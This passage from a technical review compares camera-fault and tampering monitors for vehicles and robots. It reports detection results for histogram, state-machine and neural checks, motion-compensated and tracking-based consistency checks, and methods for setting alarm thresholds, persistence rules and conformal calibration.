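| Loss of gradient | 0.637 | 0.050 | 0.963 | 0.313 | 0.050 |
| Loss of edges | 0.662 | 0.069 | 1.000 | 0.325 | 0.088 |
| Frame difference | 0.994 | 0.656 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Histogram difference | 1.000 | 0.575 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
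| State machine | 0.713 | 0.069 | 0.938 | 0.488 | 0.100 |

The histogram check used the Bhattacharyya distance from the clean reference, with a threshold of 0.35. It found every fault, but it also flagged every lighting step and 15% of the unaltered clips. Histogram correlation was not tested here, but it also reacts strongly to exposure, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better.

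The state machine raised far fewer false alarms but missed half of the scene switches, probably in part because it requires detail to fall. Its F1 score was 0.800, against 0.777 for the histogram check, a difference within the margin of error. The results on individual sequences favor the state machine more clearly. It alone was right on 81 sequences and the histogram check alone on 46, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

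The test also favoured the state machine, because the synthetic faults matched its thresholds. The covers shifted the mean brightness by 24 to 40 levels, inside the accepted range of 20 to 45. The scene switches shifted it by 95, just above the threshold of 80, and the lighting steps by 70, just below it. Ma and colleagues recognised this problem and ran another test with a wide range of magnitudes, varying the threshold of every check. Averaged over false-positive rates of up to 5%, recall was about 0.49 for the state machine, 0.42 for loss of gradient, 0.39 for the histogram check and 0.27 for frame difference. The state machine still came first, but by a much smaller margin than in the table.

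Smaller experiments tested parts of the design separately. Clean-only updating made no measurable difference in the main test, probably because each clip received a single score, so an alarm that started and then stopped still counted as a detection. In a separate test of whether the alarm continued while the cover stayed in place, the clean reference kept the alarm on in every sequence, while a window that included all frames adapted to the cover and lost the alarm in every sequence. Removing the gate for sharp brightness jumps raised false alarms on rapid lighting changes from 13 to 46 of 60 sequences, and on day-night switches from 0 to 14 of 60.

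### Results on longer and more varied video

The state machine did much worse on UHCTD, a public dataset of surveillance video recorded over several days by two cameras, with covers, blur and camera movement added synthetically. Across about 4.5 million frames, it flagged 2.8% of the tampered frames from one camera and 2.1% from the other. It also flagged 4.9% and 3.9% of the normal frames, so it was more likely to flag a normal frame than a tampered one. The histogram check flagged 89.7% and 66.8% of the tampered frames, but also 78.4% and 56.9% of the normal ones, which is only slightly better than flagging frames at random.

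Ma and colleagues attribute the low recall to faults that the detector was not meant to catch, such as a moved camera. They counted only 22 of the 576 tampering events as in scope, and the detector found 9 of these, including 6 of 9 covers. It found 6 of the 382 events that were clearly out of scope. The higher detection rate for in-scope events supports their explanation less than it seems to, because an event counted as in scope only if one of its first 300 frames met the detector's own brightness and gradient conditions, and the detector still missed more than half of those events.

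They also tried neural networks on UHCTD. One check measured the distance between embeddings from ResNet18, a small image-recognition network used without further training. It is the study's closest match to the cosine-distance checks described earlier. On a sample of 1,200 frames, it reached an F1 score of 0.681, with a recall of 0.767 and a false-positive rate of 0.207. When they limited the false-positive rate to 5%, recall fell to 0.392. That is far better than the state machine's result on the full video, though the samples differ.

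Training helped, but only on the camera that supplied the training images. Ma and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet18 on two days of video from camera A. On two later days from the same camera, the retrained network had a recall of 0.890 with a false-positive rate of 0.049. On camera B, it caught no tampering at any threshold that kept the false-positive rate at or below 0.05.

Thresholds for simpler checks also did not transfer reliably between cameras, even though each camera kept its own clean reference. Thresholds set on camera A were too cautious for camera B, and those set on camera B could raise too many false alarms on camera A. The experiment covered only two cameras, but a carmaker that sets one threshold for every camera in a fleet should expect the same difficulty.

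Using another camera's reference is even worse. On still photographs from two outdoor cameras, a histogram check that did this flagged 97% to 100% of the normal images. The state machine's cover test flagged less than 1% of the normal images but caught only 28% to 39% of the blocked lenses.

The state machine had the best false-alarm result, with none in 9.09 hours of untampered video. That is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.33 false alarms an hour, or about eight a day for each camera. Most of the clips came from a collection whose clips averaged about 94 seconds, so the light had little time to change. This may be why the result looks so much better than the one on UHCTD. The histogram check raised no false alarms on that collection's mostly still scenes, but it raised 46 an hour on a second set with camera shake, bad weather and moving cameras. The second set is closer to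 what a vehicle records, but it lasted only about half an hour.

Ma and colleagues also ran the detector on 4,106 clips from practical use. It raised an alarm on 25, and a later review confirmed tampering in 9 of them. They checked by hand 69 of the clips that had raised no alarm and found two misses. In both, an object close to the lens had removed the detail but changed the brightness by an amount outside the accepted range. The detector would miss a black image for the same reason.

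### NVIDIA's Safety AI Monitor

NVIDIA's Safety AI Monitor uses a fixed reference for each camera. It monitors cameras placed around a building, which NVIDIA says let robots detect more than they can with their own sensors. Since these cameras don't move, a stored description of their normal images is more useful than it would be for a camera on a car.

During installation, an operator runs the monitor in LEARN mode (for 300 seconds in the documented examples) to record each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, level of detail and colour. In ACTIVE mode, the monitor compares incoming frames with that record. According to NVIDIA, it can detect a blocked or fogged lens, loss of focus, abnormal exposure or colour, lost streams and heavy packet loss.

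The list does not include frozen video. A frozen copy of a healthy image would match the stored record well, so there is no reason to expect the comparison alone to raise an alarm.

The monitor changes a camera's status only when a condition lasts, so a brief glitch doesn't make the status flip back and forth. It reports a cause with each status, such as lost packets or poor image quality, and resends the current status every 30 seconds in case the receiving software has restarted.

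At start-up, the monitor treats every camera as untrusted until it has delivered a sustained run of healthy frames. Tesla's recent recall notice, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed*, describes a software fault that could keep camera images from reaching the driver's display for up to 11 seconds after power-up. A monitor that treated each camera as trusted until its first bad frame would not have flagged a fault during those seconds, because there were no frames to check.

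Someone has to keep a fixed reference current. NVIDIA tells operators to repeat the learning step whenever a camera's mounting or scene changes. The five minutes of video used for learning can't include every normal condition, and if the lens is already dirty then, the dirt becomes part of the reference.

According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide*, the monitor will not start if the learning step captured too few frames, and redeploying the perception software can change the camera names, after which the stored records no longer match.

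The product also ships with default records for three cameras at an example loading dock, and uses them if it finds no learned record under a camera's name. A site that used the same camera names could therefore run the monitor with a reference from a different building. NVIDIA warns that the defaults suit only the example cameras. Ma and colleagues' tests on outdoor photographs indicate how badly a reference taken from elsewhere can perform, although NVIDIA's monitor makes a different comparison.

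The published measurements are of computing load. NVIDIA's *Runtime Profile* reports that, with three cameras, the monitor used on average 2.65% of one processor core and about 478 MB of memory. It also kept the two units of a dedicated vision processor busy for 46% and 24% of the time. The vision processor would therefore probably limit how many cameras one computer can check.

None of these documents gives a recall or false-positive rate, so it is unknown how often the monitor catches a fogged lens or wrongly flags a clear one. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe the current version, 1.3, as early access and warn that some features are not ready for production. The monitor first appeared as a preview in version 1.2. According to NVIDIA's *Known Limitations*, the monitor is off by default in the company's hardware-in-the-loop test set-up, which connects the real safety computer to a simulated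 warehouse.

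## Checks that account for motion and tracked objects

On a moving vehicle, most of the difference between successive frames comes from the vehicle's own movement. A monitor can allow for this by predicting the current frame from the previous one and counting only the unexplained difference towards an alarm. It can check a detector's output in the same way, since an object detected as a lorry 40 m ahead should still be detected as a lorry, close to the same position, a tenth of a second later.

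### Predicting the current frame

The comparison has four steps:

1. Estimate how far each part of the image should have moved since the previous frame.
2. Warp the previous frame, which means moving its pixels by that amount.
3. Mask any area that was not visible in the previous frame.
4. Measure the difference that remains.

The first step uses either ego-motion or optical flow. With ego-motion, the monitor reads the camera's movement from other sensors and calculates where each point should now appear. *Using Visual Anomaly Detection for Task Execution Monitoring* (2021) does this for a camera on a robot, using position sensors in parts such as the head and torso. A point at pixel $x$ in the first image should appear in the second at

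$$x'=KRK^{-1}x+\frac{Kt}{Z},$$

where $K$ describes the camera (mainly its focal length), $R$ is its rotation, $t$ is its change of position and $Z$ is the distance to the point. Pixel positions have a third coordinate here, which the software divides out at the end.

The distance appears only in the second term, so a monitor can predict the effect of turning without distance data. Predicting the effect of driving forwards requires either distances from lidar or a stereo camera, or an assumption that the road is flat.

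If the camera only rotates, or the scene is flat or far away, a single transformation can align one whole image with another. *Moving Objects Detection with a Moving Camera* (2020) describes this approach, including a 1994 system by Murray and Basu that used a camera's measured pan and tilt angles. Such systems subtract the aligned images to find moving objects. In a camera monitor, the differences that remain after alignment cause false alarms.

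Optical flow estimates how far each pixel has moved between two images. Software computes it from the images alone, without motion sensors or distance measurements, and it covers moving objects as well as the background.

The mask in step 3 has to cover the strip that comes into view at the edge of the image during a turn, and any background that emerges from behind nearer objects. Varghese, Bayzidi and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Temporal Consistency Metric for Video Segmentation in Highly-Automated Driving*, describe a forward-backward check for this. It computes the flow from the first frame to the second and back. A pixel that doesn't return to roughly where it started may have been hidden in one of the frames, so the monitor ignores it.

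For the last step, *OneFixer* (2026), a method for improving computer-generated driving scenes, uses the average difference over the valid pixels $\Omega$:

$$\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{p\in\Omega}\frac{\lVert I_t(p)-\mathcal W(I_{t-1})(p)\rVert_1}{3\cdot255}.$$

Here $\mathcal W(I_{t-1})$ is the warped previous frame, and the double bars denote the sum of the differences in red, green and blue. The score is 0 for a perfect prediction and at most 1. OneFixer leaves out pixels whose source lies outside the previous image and, when it has a road mask, pixels outside the road area. It doesn't separately mask newly uncovered background, so any such background in the remaining pixels still adds to the score.

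### Measured motion or optical flow

The source of the motion estimate affects which faults the check can find. If a camera turns so that the scene moves one pixel to the right, a row of five pixels, (50, 80, 120, 90, 60), might become (70, 50, 80, 120, 90) in the next frame, where the 70 is newly visible. Shifting the previous frame one pixel to the right reproduces the other four values exactly.

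Suppose a speck of dirt with a brightness of 10 covers the middle pixel in both frames, or that the camera freezes and delivers the first frame twice. The table gives the mean absolute difference in grey levels, assuming both motion estimates are perfect.

| Second frame | No warping | Warped by measured motion | Warped by optical flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirt on the lens | 22 | 45 | 0 |
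| Frozen | 0 | 32.5 | 0 |

With measured motion, the monitor predicts that the dirt and the frozen picture will move with the scene, so the fault shows up as a mismatch when they don't. Optical flow correctly estimates that neither has moved, so the warped frame matches and the score no longer reflects the fault. The mask makes the fault even harder to detect because it also removes the pixels that have just emerged from behind the dirt.

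A monitor can recover the lost information by comparing the flow with the measured motion. Similarly, *Using Visual Anomaly Detection for Task Execution Monitoring* estimates the camera's motion a second time from the images, ignoring the robot's own body, and calculates how far this estimate differs from the motion expected from the position sensors. For the vehicle camera in the earlier examples, a turn at 20 degrees per second should move the scene by about 12 pixels between frames, but a frozen camera would show no movement.

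The difference left after flow warping is more useful for sudden faults, such as a corrupted frame or a hand over the lens, because nothing in the previous frame matches the damage. The monitor should also track how much of the image it has masked. If the mask suddenly grows from 2% to 60% of the frame, a low score for the rest is weak evidence that the camera is working.

### Where the prediction fails

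Errors in the measured motion misalign the whole predicted image. If the measured turning rate is wrong by one degree per second, the prediction for the same camera is off by about 0.6 pixels at 30 frames per second, which matters only along sharp edges. Skidding wheels can cause much larger errors. A faulty motion sensor should make the images from every camera on the vehicle differ from their predictions at once, which helps to distinguish a sensor fault from a camera fault. Even with perfect sensors, a prediction from ego-motion alone will be wrong around a lorry crossing a junction, because the lorry moves independently of the vehicle.

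Optical flow follows the lorry but makes other errors. Chanda and Kumar (2026), in *Foundation Model Driven Optical Flow*, tested a flow network on computer-rendered video. Its error averaged 1.4 pixels overall, but 5.9 where the image had moved by more than 40 pixels, 6.5 for pixels with no counterpart in the other frame, and 7.2 in areas of fine detail. At ten frames per second and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car that makes a right-angle turn in four seconds moves the centre of the image by about 39 pixels per frame. An ordinary turn at a junction is therefore close to the range where this network is much less accurate.

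Sharp turns also cause motion blur. If the previous frame is sharp and the current one is blurred, they differ along every edge even when perfectly aligned. A lens that has been out of focus for an hour blurs both frames equally, so the check passes them.

Because many displacements match equally well on a blank wall or a smooth road, the estimated flow there is little better than a guess. The difference that remains after motion compensation is small whether the flow is right or wrong, so a low score from such a scene is weak evidence that the camera works.

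Bad weather is a particular problem because it degrades the images used to estimate the flow. Chanda and Kumar measured how far the estimated flow changed when they replaced clean images with corrupted ones. Rain changed it by an average of 13.0 pixels, spatter by 10.1, snow by 8.9 and frost by 8.6. A change in brightness changed it by only 0.3 pixels.

The final score lacks that tolerance of brightness. If a car leaves a tunnel and every colour value rises by 60 levels, the formula above gives about 0.24 even with perfect flow. The monitor would have to match the exposure first or use a measure such as correlation in the last step.

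Other flow networks have similar weaknesses, though some are more accurate. In *RobustSpring*, Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) applied 20 kinds of corruption to video from the same source and found that all nine flow models they tested were sensitive to them. Zhang (2022), in *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation*, also notes that highly accurate flow is hard to obtain for comparing successive frames. If rain disrupts the flow, the score may well rise, and an alarm would be justified. But the monitor could not easily distinguish an unusable image from a flow failure on an image that the detector could still handle.

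### Comparing what the network makes of each frame

Varghese and colleagues warp a network's output instead of the image. Their networks perform semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel a class such as road, car or pedestrian. They use optical flow to align the previous label map with the current one, then compare the two. For each class, they divide the number of pixels that have that label in both maps by the number that have it in either, then average the results across classes. A score of 1 means the maps agree completely.

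The score's correlation with the networks' accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.97 across 17 combinations of network and video. In 12 of these, a stronger network supplied the "correct" labels, so those correlations partly measure agreement between two networks. Even with the cameras working normally, the average score on the main dataset was only 0.66 to 0.79. A monitor would need a baseline for its own network before it could treat a low score as a sign of a fault.

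The four flow methods were also slow. The fastest took 0.36 seconds per pair of frames, and the most accurate took 3.7 seconds. Newer hardware would shorten those times, but comparing histograms takes far less computation.

Some faults change a segmentation map so obviously that a monitor can detect them from one frame. In *APSS Metrics for Fault Detection*, Turco, Fezza and colleagues (2025) measure the area, position, symmetry and shape of each class in the map, where shape is the approximate number of right angles along the class's outline. They record the normal range of each measure on a fault-free network, then raise an alarm when any measure falls outside its range.

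They tested this on a small segmentation network by flipping the most significant bit of randomly chosen weights, the numbers a network learns in training. From 8,439 such faults and 500 street images, they selected 68,001 output maps and labelled each by hand as critical or tolerable. The method detected over 99% of the critical faults without a correct map for comparison.

The test set made high accuracy easier to achieve. About 88% of the maps were critical, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have been right about 88% of the time. In 43% of the maps, every pixel had the same label, usually "road". The faults tested were also hardware faults inside the network. A muddy lens might instead produce a plausible map with one pedestrian missing, which is much harder to recognise from area or symmetry.

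Following these four measures over time could help with that case, because a pedestrian's area would drop to zero between two frames. It would help less with a permanent hardware fault. The map would change when the fault began, but if every later map showed only road, successive maps would be identical.

### Following objects from frame to frame

An object tracker links detections of the same object in successive frames. A common method measures how much each outline in one frame overlaps each outline in the next, then selects the set of matches with the greatest total overlap. The monitor can then check whether an object has vanished, changed class or moved impossibly far.

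The distance check needs the time between frames and a maximum speed. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and its camera detects a vehicle 40 m ahead. In the next frame, 0.1 seconds later, the vehicle is 46 m ahead. The car has moved 2 m, so the vehicle appears to have moved 8 m, a speed of 80 m/s (288 km/h).

The monitor allows a maximum speed of 50 m/s and an error of up to 1 m in each distance measurement. The greatest movement it should accept is

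$$v_{\max}\Delta t+2\varepsilon=50\times0.1+2\times1=7\text{ m},$$

so it flags the 8 m jump. Had it ignored the car's own movement, it would have seen a change of only 6 m and raised no alarm. If the detector misses the vehicle in one frame, the interval doubles and the limit rises to 12 m.

Such a jump can come from a poor distance estimate, a tracker that has confused two vehicles, or a late frame. Suppose the second image was taken 0.4 seconds after the first, but the timestamps are only 0.1 seconds apart. An oncoming vehicle at 25 m/s will be 18 m closer, and the monitor will attribute 16 m of that change to the vehicle's own motion. The monitor will miss the error if the tracked vehicle is ahead and moving at the same speed as the car, because the distance between them will not change.

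In *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues use a maximum speed to decide where a person might be when the sensors disagree. In their simulated factory, a camera system and radio tags both locate each worker, and the two positions must stay within 5 cm of each other for half a second. If they don't, the system assumes the worker may have walked at maximum speed in any direction from the last agreed position. At 2 m/s, for example, a worker could be up to 3 m away after 1.5 seconds. The system stops a robot if the worker might have entered the area around it.

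A disappearing object is weaker evidence than an impossible speed, because detectors often lose objects in good images. When Ramanagopal and colleagues counted every lost car on KITTI as a miss, the average precision was 0.65–0.87, and their classifier raised it to 0.87–0.94. Track length was not among the properties that helped the classifier most, although a car seen for 50 frames might seem better evidence than one seen for two.

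A monitor would have to look for patterns in lost objects to connect them with a camera fault. A single lost car is probably a detector error. A camera fault is more likely if every object in the camera's view disappears in the same frame while the lidar still detects them. Tracks that repeatedly end at the same patch of the image, wherever the vehicle drives, suggest dirt on that part of the lens.

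### An early object monitor

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) built an early monitor of this kind, described in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*. Ordinary trackers often link only objects of the same class, so if a detector labels a car as a van in the next frame, the tracker reports that a car has vanished and a van has appeared. Chen and colleagues' monitor hides the classes, tracks the objects by position and appearance, then restores the classes and compares them, so it can report that one object has changed class.

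This method can mix up objects that are close together. To reduce false alarms, the monitor can accept any object within a set distance as a possible match. But if a car's label changes to "van" while another car is right beside it, the monitor may accept the second car as the match and raise no alarm.

A separate part of the monitor divides the image into 54 regions and records where and at what sizes each class appeared in the training labels. In one example, the detector mistook a traffic light for a van, and the monitor flagged the detection because no van in the training data had been that small in that region.

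Chen and colleagues first inserted errors into correct labels from KITTI. They then ran the monitor on a real detector's output in five scenes and checked the alarms by hand. The last column gives the totals for those five scenes.

| Alarm | Inserted errors found | False alarms | Correct alarms on real detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed class | 180 of 180 | 2 | 153 of 167 |
| Lost object | 109 of 112 | 10 | 486 of 565 |
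| Abnormal size | 47 of 50 | 6 | 42 of 50 |
| Abnormal location | 27 of 34 | 5 | 4 of 4 |

Most alarms on real detections were correct, but because only the alarms were checked, the last column doesn't show how many errors the monitor missed. None of the tests involved a faulty camera. The monitor took 0.04 to 0.07 seconds per frame on average but up to 0.155 seconds, so it can't always keep up with ten frames per second. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) developed the approach further in *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions* and report that it finds most of the abnormalities in their tests.

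### How much a short history helps

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) measured the benefit of adding earlier frames to an otherwise identical monitor. The monitor works with lidar, not camera images. It reduces each channel of a lidar object detector's internal activations to five statistics: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network then uses these statistics from four successive frames to estimate the probability that the detector has missed an object in the latest one.

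The test covered 6,019 frames from the nuScenes driving dataset. In 918 of them, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to each side. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the frames with misses, the false-positive rate fell from 0.818 to 0.759.

That is about 300 fewer false alarms in this test, out of roughly 4,200. The improved monitor still flagged three-quarters of the frames in which the detector had missed nothing. About 18% of its alarms would have been correct, compared with 15% for a monitor that flagged every frame. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as a lightweight additional signal, not as an alarm to use by itself.

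A version that used a third layer of the detector improved its AUROC by a similar amount, from 0.679 to 0.692, but not its false-positive rate at 95% recall. Two frames gave most of the AUROC gain, and extending the history to eight added almost nothing.

TRIM gives some reason to try a short history of frames for camera monitoring, since the extra frames added only about 0.05 milliseconds to the small network's running time. It does not estimate how many blocked or frozen cameras such a monitor would catch. The lidar was not deliberately damaged, and the monitor was designed to detect missed objects, many of which a healthy sensor might barely register. A covered lens changes the image far more abruptly, so a history might help more, or a single frame might be enough. The number of frames also does not transfer directly, because four frames spanned 1.5 seconds in this test but would span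 a tenth of a second on a camera running at 30 frames per second.

### Steady errors and sudden pedestrians

All of these temporal checks assume that errors come and go while the real world changes smoothly, so they can miss persistent errors. If a detector labels a parked ambulance as a van in every frame, the track is consistent. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) combines a classifier's predictions along each animal's track and warns that doing so can reinforce the classifier's systematic errors, especially for rare species.

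Damage to the image can also be steady over time. Oei and colleagues gave their simulated frost a pattern that stayed coherent from frame to frame, as real frost on a lens would, but used different patterns for the left and right cameras. Comparing the two cameras' images could therefore reveal frost that comparing successive frames misses.

Flagging a real object as an error is the more dangerous mistake. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van appears suddenly in the middle of the image, with no earlier track. Varghese and colleagues make an exception for objects that emerge from behind others, and a monitor could check whether a new detection is next to an object nearer the camera. This check fails if the detector has also missed the van. Chen and colleagues' region check could also flag a real pedestrian if nobody in the training data had stood in that part of the image.

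An alarm of this kind is a reason to check the camera, but the vehicle should still respond to the pedestrian. At ten frames per second, a car moving at 50 km/h that waited for three detections in a row would travel another 2.8 m before it began to brake.

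## Turning scores into alarms: thresholds, persistence and response

Engineers choose an alarm threshold by checking how often it would raise a false alarm on healthy recordings and how many faults it would catch on faulty ones. They commonly score every healthy frame, pick the threshold that only 0.1% of the scores exceed, and then measure recall on the faulty recordings. Working vehicles seldom record a cracked lens or a frozen stream, so most faulty recordings have to be synthetic. Possenti and colleagues, for example, inject freezes and delays into recorded drives.

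A more sensitive threshold catches more faults, but catching the last few usually causes many more false alarms. With the lidar monitor TRIM, Yatbaz and colleagues caught half of the frames with missed objects while also flagging 24% of the other frames. Catching 80% meant flagging 50% of the others, and catching 99% meant flagging more than 90%.

### Splitting the recordings

The frames that test a threshold must come from different drives than the frames that set it. Successive frames are nearly identical, so if odd-numbered frames set the threshold and even-numbered frames test it, the test only repeats the calibration. Published datasets can have this flaw. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) examines 5,000 images from the car-parts supplier Valeo, mostly in sequences of seven or eight consecutive frames. The original split put frames from the same sequence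 into both the training set and the test set, so the paper re-splits the images by sequence.

Such leakage can inflate results. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) reports an experiment on the driving dataset Cirrus in which leaking 10% and then 20% of the images between the two sets raised an object detector's scores by more than 12% at each step.

Two separate drives can follow the same street, so separating data by drive does not guarantee that the test locations are new. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends separating data by place, time and image features, and cites a road-mapping study in which performance dropped significantly at new locations. The test should also include cameras not used for calibration, because thresholds transferred unreliably between the two cameras Ma and colleagues tried.

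### Day, night and tunnels

Healthy frames score differently in different conditions. Suppose a threshold flags 0.1% of healthy frames by day and 2% at night, when images are noisier and headlights sweep across them. If 90% of the recordings are from daytime, the overall rate is 0.29%, which is too high for day and too low for night. At 30 frames per second, the monitor would flag 108 healthy frames an hour by day and 2,160 at night.

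Engineers can set a separate threshold for each condition, and another for the few seconds at each end of a tunnel. *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor for robots, similarly varies its thresholds with elapsed time or the stage of the task. The signal that selects the threshold should not come from the camera under test. If the monitor switches to its lenient night threshold whenever the image is dark, a covered lens will trigger the switch. A clock, a map of tunnels or a separate light sensor avoids this.

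Another option is a threshold that adjusts itself. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common rule for this:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha).$$

Here $q_t$ is the threshold, $e_t$ is 1 if the frame raised an alarm and 0 if not, $\alpha$ is the target alarm rate, and $\eta$ sets how fast the threshold adjusts. Each alarm raises the threshold and each frame without an alarm lowers it slightly, so the long-run alarm rate stays on target even if the light changes.

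The alarm rate also stays on target during a lasting fault. A sudden fault that raises the score by $\delta$ produces about $\delta/\eta$ extra alarms before the threshold catches up. In Atarmla's simulations, with $\eta=0.05$ and a target rate of 10%, a rise of 2 units produced exactly 40 extra alarms. Slow faults are harder to notice. One that grew to eight times the standard deviation of the noise never pushed the alarm rate above 14%, while a sudden fault half that size pushed it to 26%.

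Atarmla also proves a limit on every decision rule. Suppose a monitor must tolerate changes in light that move the score by up to $v$ per frame in either direction. A fault that moves the score by up to $2v$ per frame can then escape detection, however large its total effect becomes. For example, if mud raises the score by $2v$ per frame while improving light lowers it by $v$, the score rises by $v$ per frame, exactly as it might at dusk with a clean lens. This is a worst case for a single stream of scores, and a light sensor outside the camera could distinguish mud from dusk.

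### How long to wait

The 108 false flags an hour by day are too many to act on individually. A persistence rule waits until the condition has lasted for several frames. If the rule requires three flagged frames in a row, and errors in successive frames are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to

$$108{,}000\times0.001^3\approx0.0001\text{ per hour},$$

or roughly one a year of nonstop driving.

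But successive frames are not independent, because low sun that causes a false flag in one frame will probably do the same in the next. Suppose that after each false flag there is a 90% chance of another in the next frame. The 108 flags then form about 11 runs with an average length of ten frames, and 81% of the runs last at least three frames. That gives nearly nine false alarms an hour, about 80,000 times the first estimate. To get below one an hour, the rule would have to require 24 consecutive flagged frames.

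At 30 frames per second, three frames take 100 ms, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m. Twenty-four frames take 0.8 seconds, or 24 m. An alarm that requires consecutive flagged frames can take longer if the check flags a fault only intermittently. If the check flags each faulty frame with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others, three flags in a row take 6.4 frames on average. With a probability of 0.3, they take about 51 frames, or 1.7 seconds.

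Counting flags within a sliding window tolerates such gaps. *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026) uses a window of $W$ frames, about 0.4 seconds of video. With $y_k=1$ for a flagged frame, the alarm starts when

$$\sum_{k=t-W+1}^{t}y_k\ge N_{\text{on}}$$

and ends when the same sum falls to $N_{\text{off}}$ or below, where $N_{\text{off}}$ is smaller than $N_{\text{on}}$.

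Persistence rules can greatly reduce false alarms when false detections are brief. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a drop in false fire alarms from 52% to 4%, mainly from requiring several consecutive detections. A camera monitor would gain less if its false alarms come from low sun or a long tunnel, because these conditions last for many frames.

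An alarm rule that requires three flags in a row works only if the check keeps flagging the fault. Comparing each frame with the previous one flags a suddenly covered lens only once, because the covered frames that follow resemble each other, so this rule needs a comparison with a clean reference instead.

### Separate thresholds for start and recovery

With a single threshold of 0.10, distance scores of 0.11, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.09 switch an alarm on and off twice. Separate thresholds for starting and ending the alarm, a method known as hysteresis, prevent this. For a distance score $d_t$ and an alarm state $a_t$, the rule is

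$$a_t=\begin{cases}1,&d_t\ge\theta_{\text{start}}\\0,&d_t\le\theta_{\text{end}}\\a_{t-1},&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\theta_{\text{end}}<\theta_{\text{start}}$. If the alarm starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.05, the four scores produce one continuous alarm.

In *LSRE*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of rule to a monitor for driving hazards, such as a stopped school bus. In 30 minutes of simulated normal driving, it cut the share of falsely flagged frames from 8.29% to 0.98%. The improvement must come from a stricter threshold for starting an alarm, because hysteresis by itself can only prolong alarms. A stricter starting threshold usually delays or misses some real alarms. At the monitor's ten frames per second, 0.98% is still about 350 falsely flagged frames an hour.

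After an alarm, a monitor can also require a run of healthy frames before the vehicle uses the camera again. NVIDIA's monitor has a similar requirement at start-up. This keeps the camera out of use for longer after each false alarm. If the vehicle ignores a camera for three seconds after every alarm, nine false alarms an hour put that camera out of use for 27 seconds, or 0.75% of the time.

### Combining several checks

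No single check covers every fault, so a monitor usually needs a rule for combining several checks. An OR rule raises an alarm if any check does, and an AND rule only if all of them do. A weighted-score rule adds the weighted results and applies one threshold to the total.

The table compares these rules for two checks, each with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. The scores are assumed to be independent and normally distributed. The weighted score gives both checks equal weight, and its threshold is also set for a false-positive rate of 0.01.

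| Rule | Recall if both checks respond to the fault | Recall if only one responds | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.020 |
| AND | 0.64 | 0.008 | 0.0001 |
| Weighted score | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.010 |

AND is useless for combining a freeze check with a cover check, because the first is triggered by too little change between frames and the second by too much. OR suits checks for different faults. *ReAP* uses OR to combine a monitor that detects failures with one that predicts them, and calibrates each separately. False alarms add up under OR, so if ten checks must keep their combined false-alarm rate within 0.1%, the simplest safe choice is to allow each one 0.01%.

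AND and weighted scores suit checks that detect different signs of the same fault, such as lost detail and a change in brightness. AND performs better than in the table if engineers loosen the individual thresholds until the overall false-positive rate reaches the permitted limit. At an overall rate of 0.01, its recall for faults that affect both checks rises to 0.94, slightly above OR's 0.92 at the same rate. In practice the scores are rarely independent. A tunnel exit can trigger two brightness-based checks at once, so AND removes few of these false alarms.

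Scores need a common scale before they are weighted and combined, because a histogram correlation of 0.9 and a cosine distance of 0.1 are not comparable. One option is to replace each score with its rank among scores from healthy input. The weights should come from faulty recordings, so the rule's accuracy depends on how well those recordings represent real faults.

A state machine can combine all these rules and add memory, as in Ma and colleagues' detector. But any gate that blocks false alarms can also hide a real fault.

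### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a guaranteed false-positive rate, without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. It compares a new score $s$ with $n$ scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ from healthy recordings and calculates a p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\lvert\{i:s_i\ge s\}\rvert}{n+1}.$$

The monitor flags the frame if $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the permitted false-positive rate. With $n$ healthy scores, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so at a rate of 0.001 the monitor cannot raise an alarm with fewer than 999 healthy scores.

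The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the healthy scores and the new one is equally likely. A healthy new score is then equally likely to take any rank, so it has a one in a thousand chance of landing in the top 0.1%. Video frames break this assumption because nearby frames are often alike. For example, ten minutes of driving into low sun gives 18,000 frames that all show the same low sun.

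A better approach is to treat whole drives as the exchangeable units, just as Kapoor and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on whole runs. Each healthy drive then contributes only the score of its worst frame. With 99 drives, setting the threshold at the 90th smallest of these scores gives a new drive of the same kind at least a 90% chance of producing no false flags. This approach needs many drives, since a 99.9% chance would require at least 999.

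*ConfGuard* (2026) tested this difference on a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance. Calibration on separate time windows failed to meet the 5% false-alarm limit, while calibration on whole machine histories met it on both datasets. The paper also concludes that the calibration machines must come from the same conditions in which the monitor will be used. Similarly, calibrating a camera monitor on sunny drives, however many, doesn't guarantee its false-alarm rate in snow.

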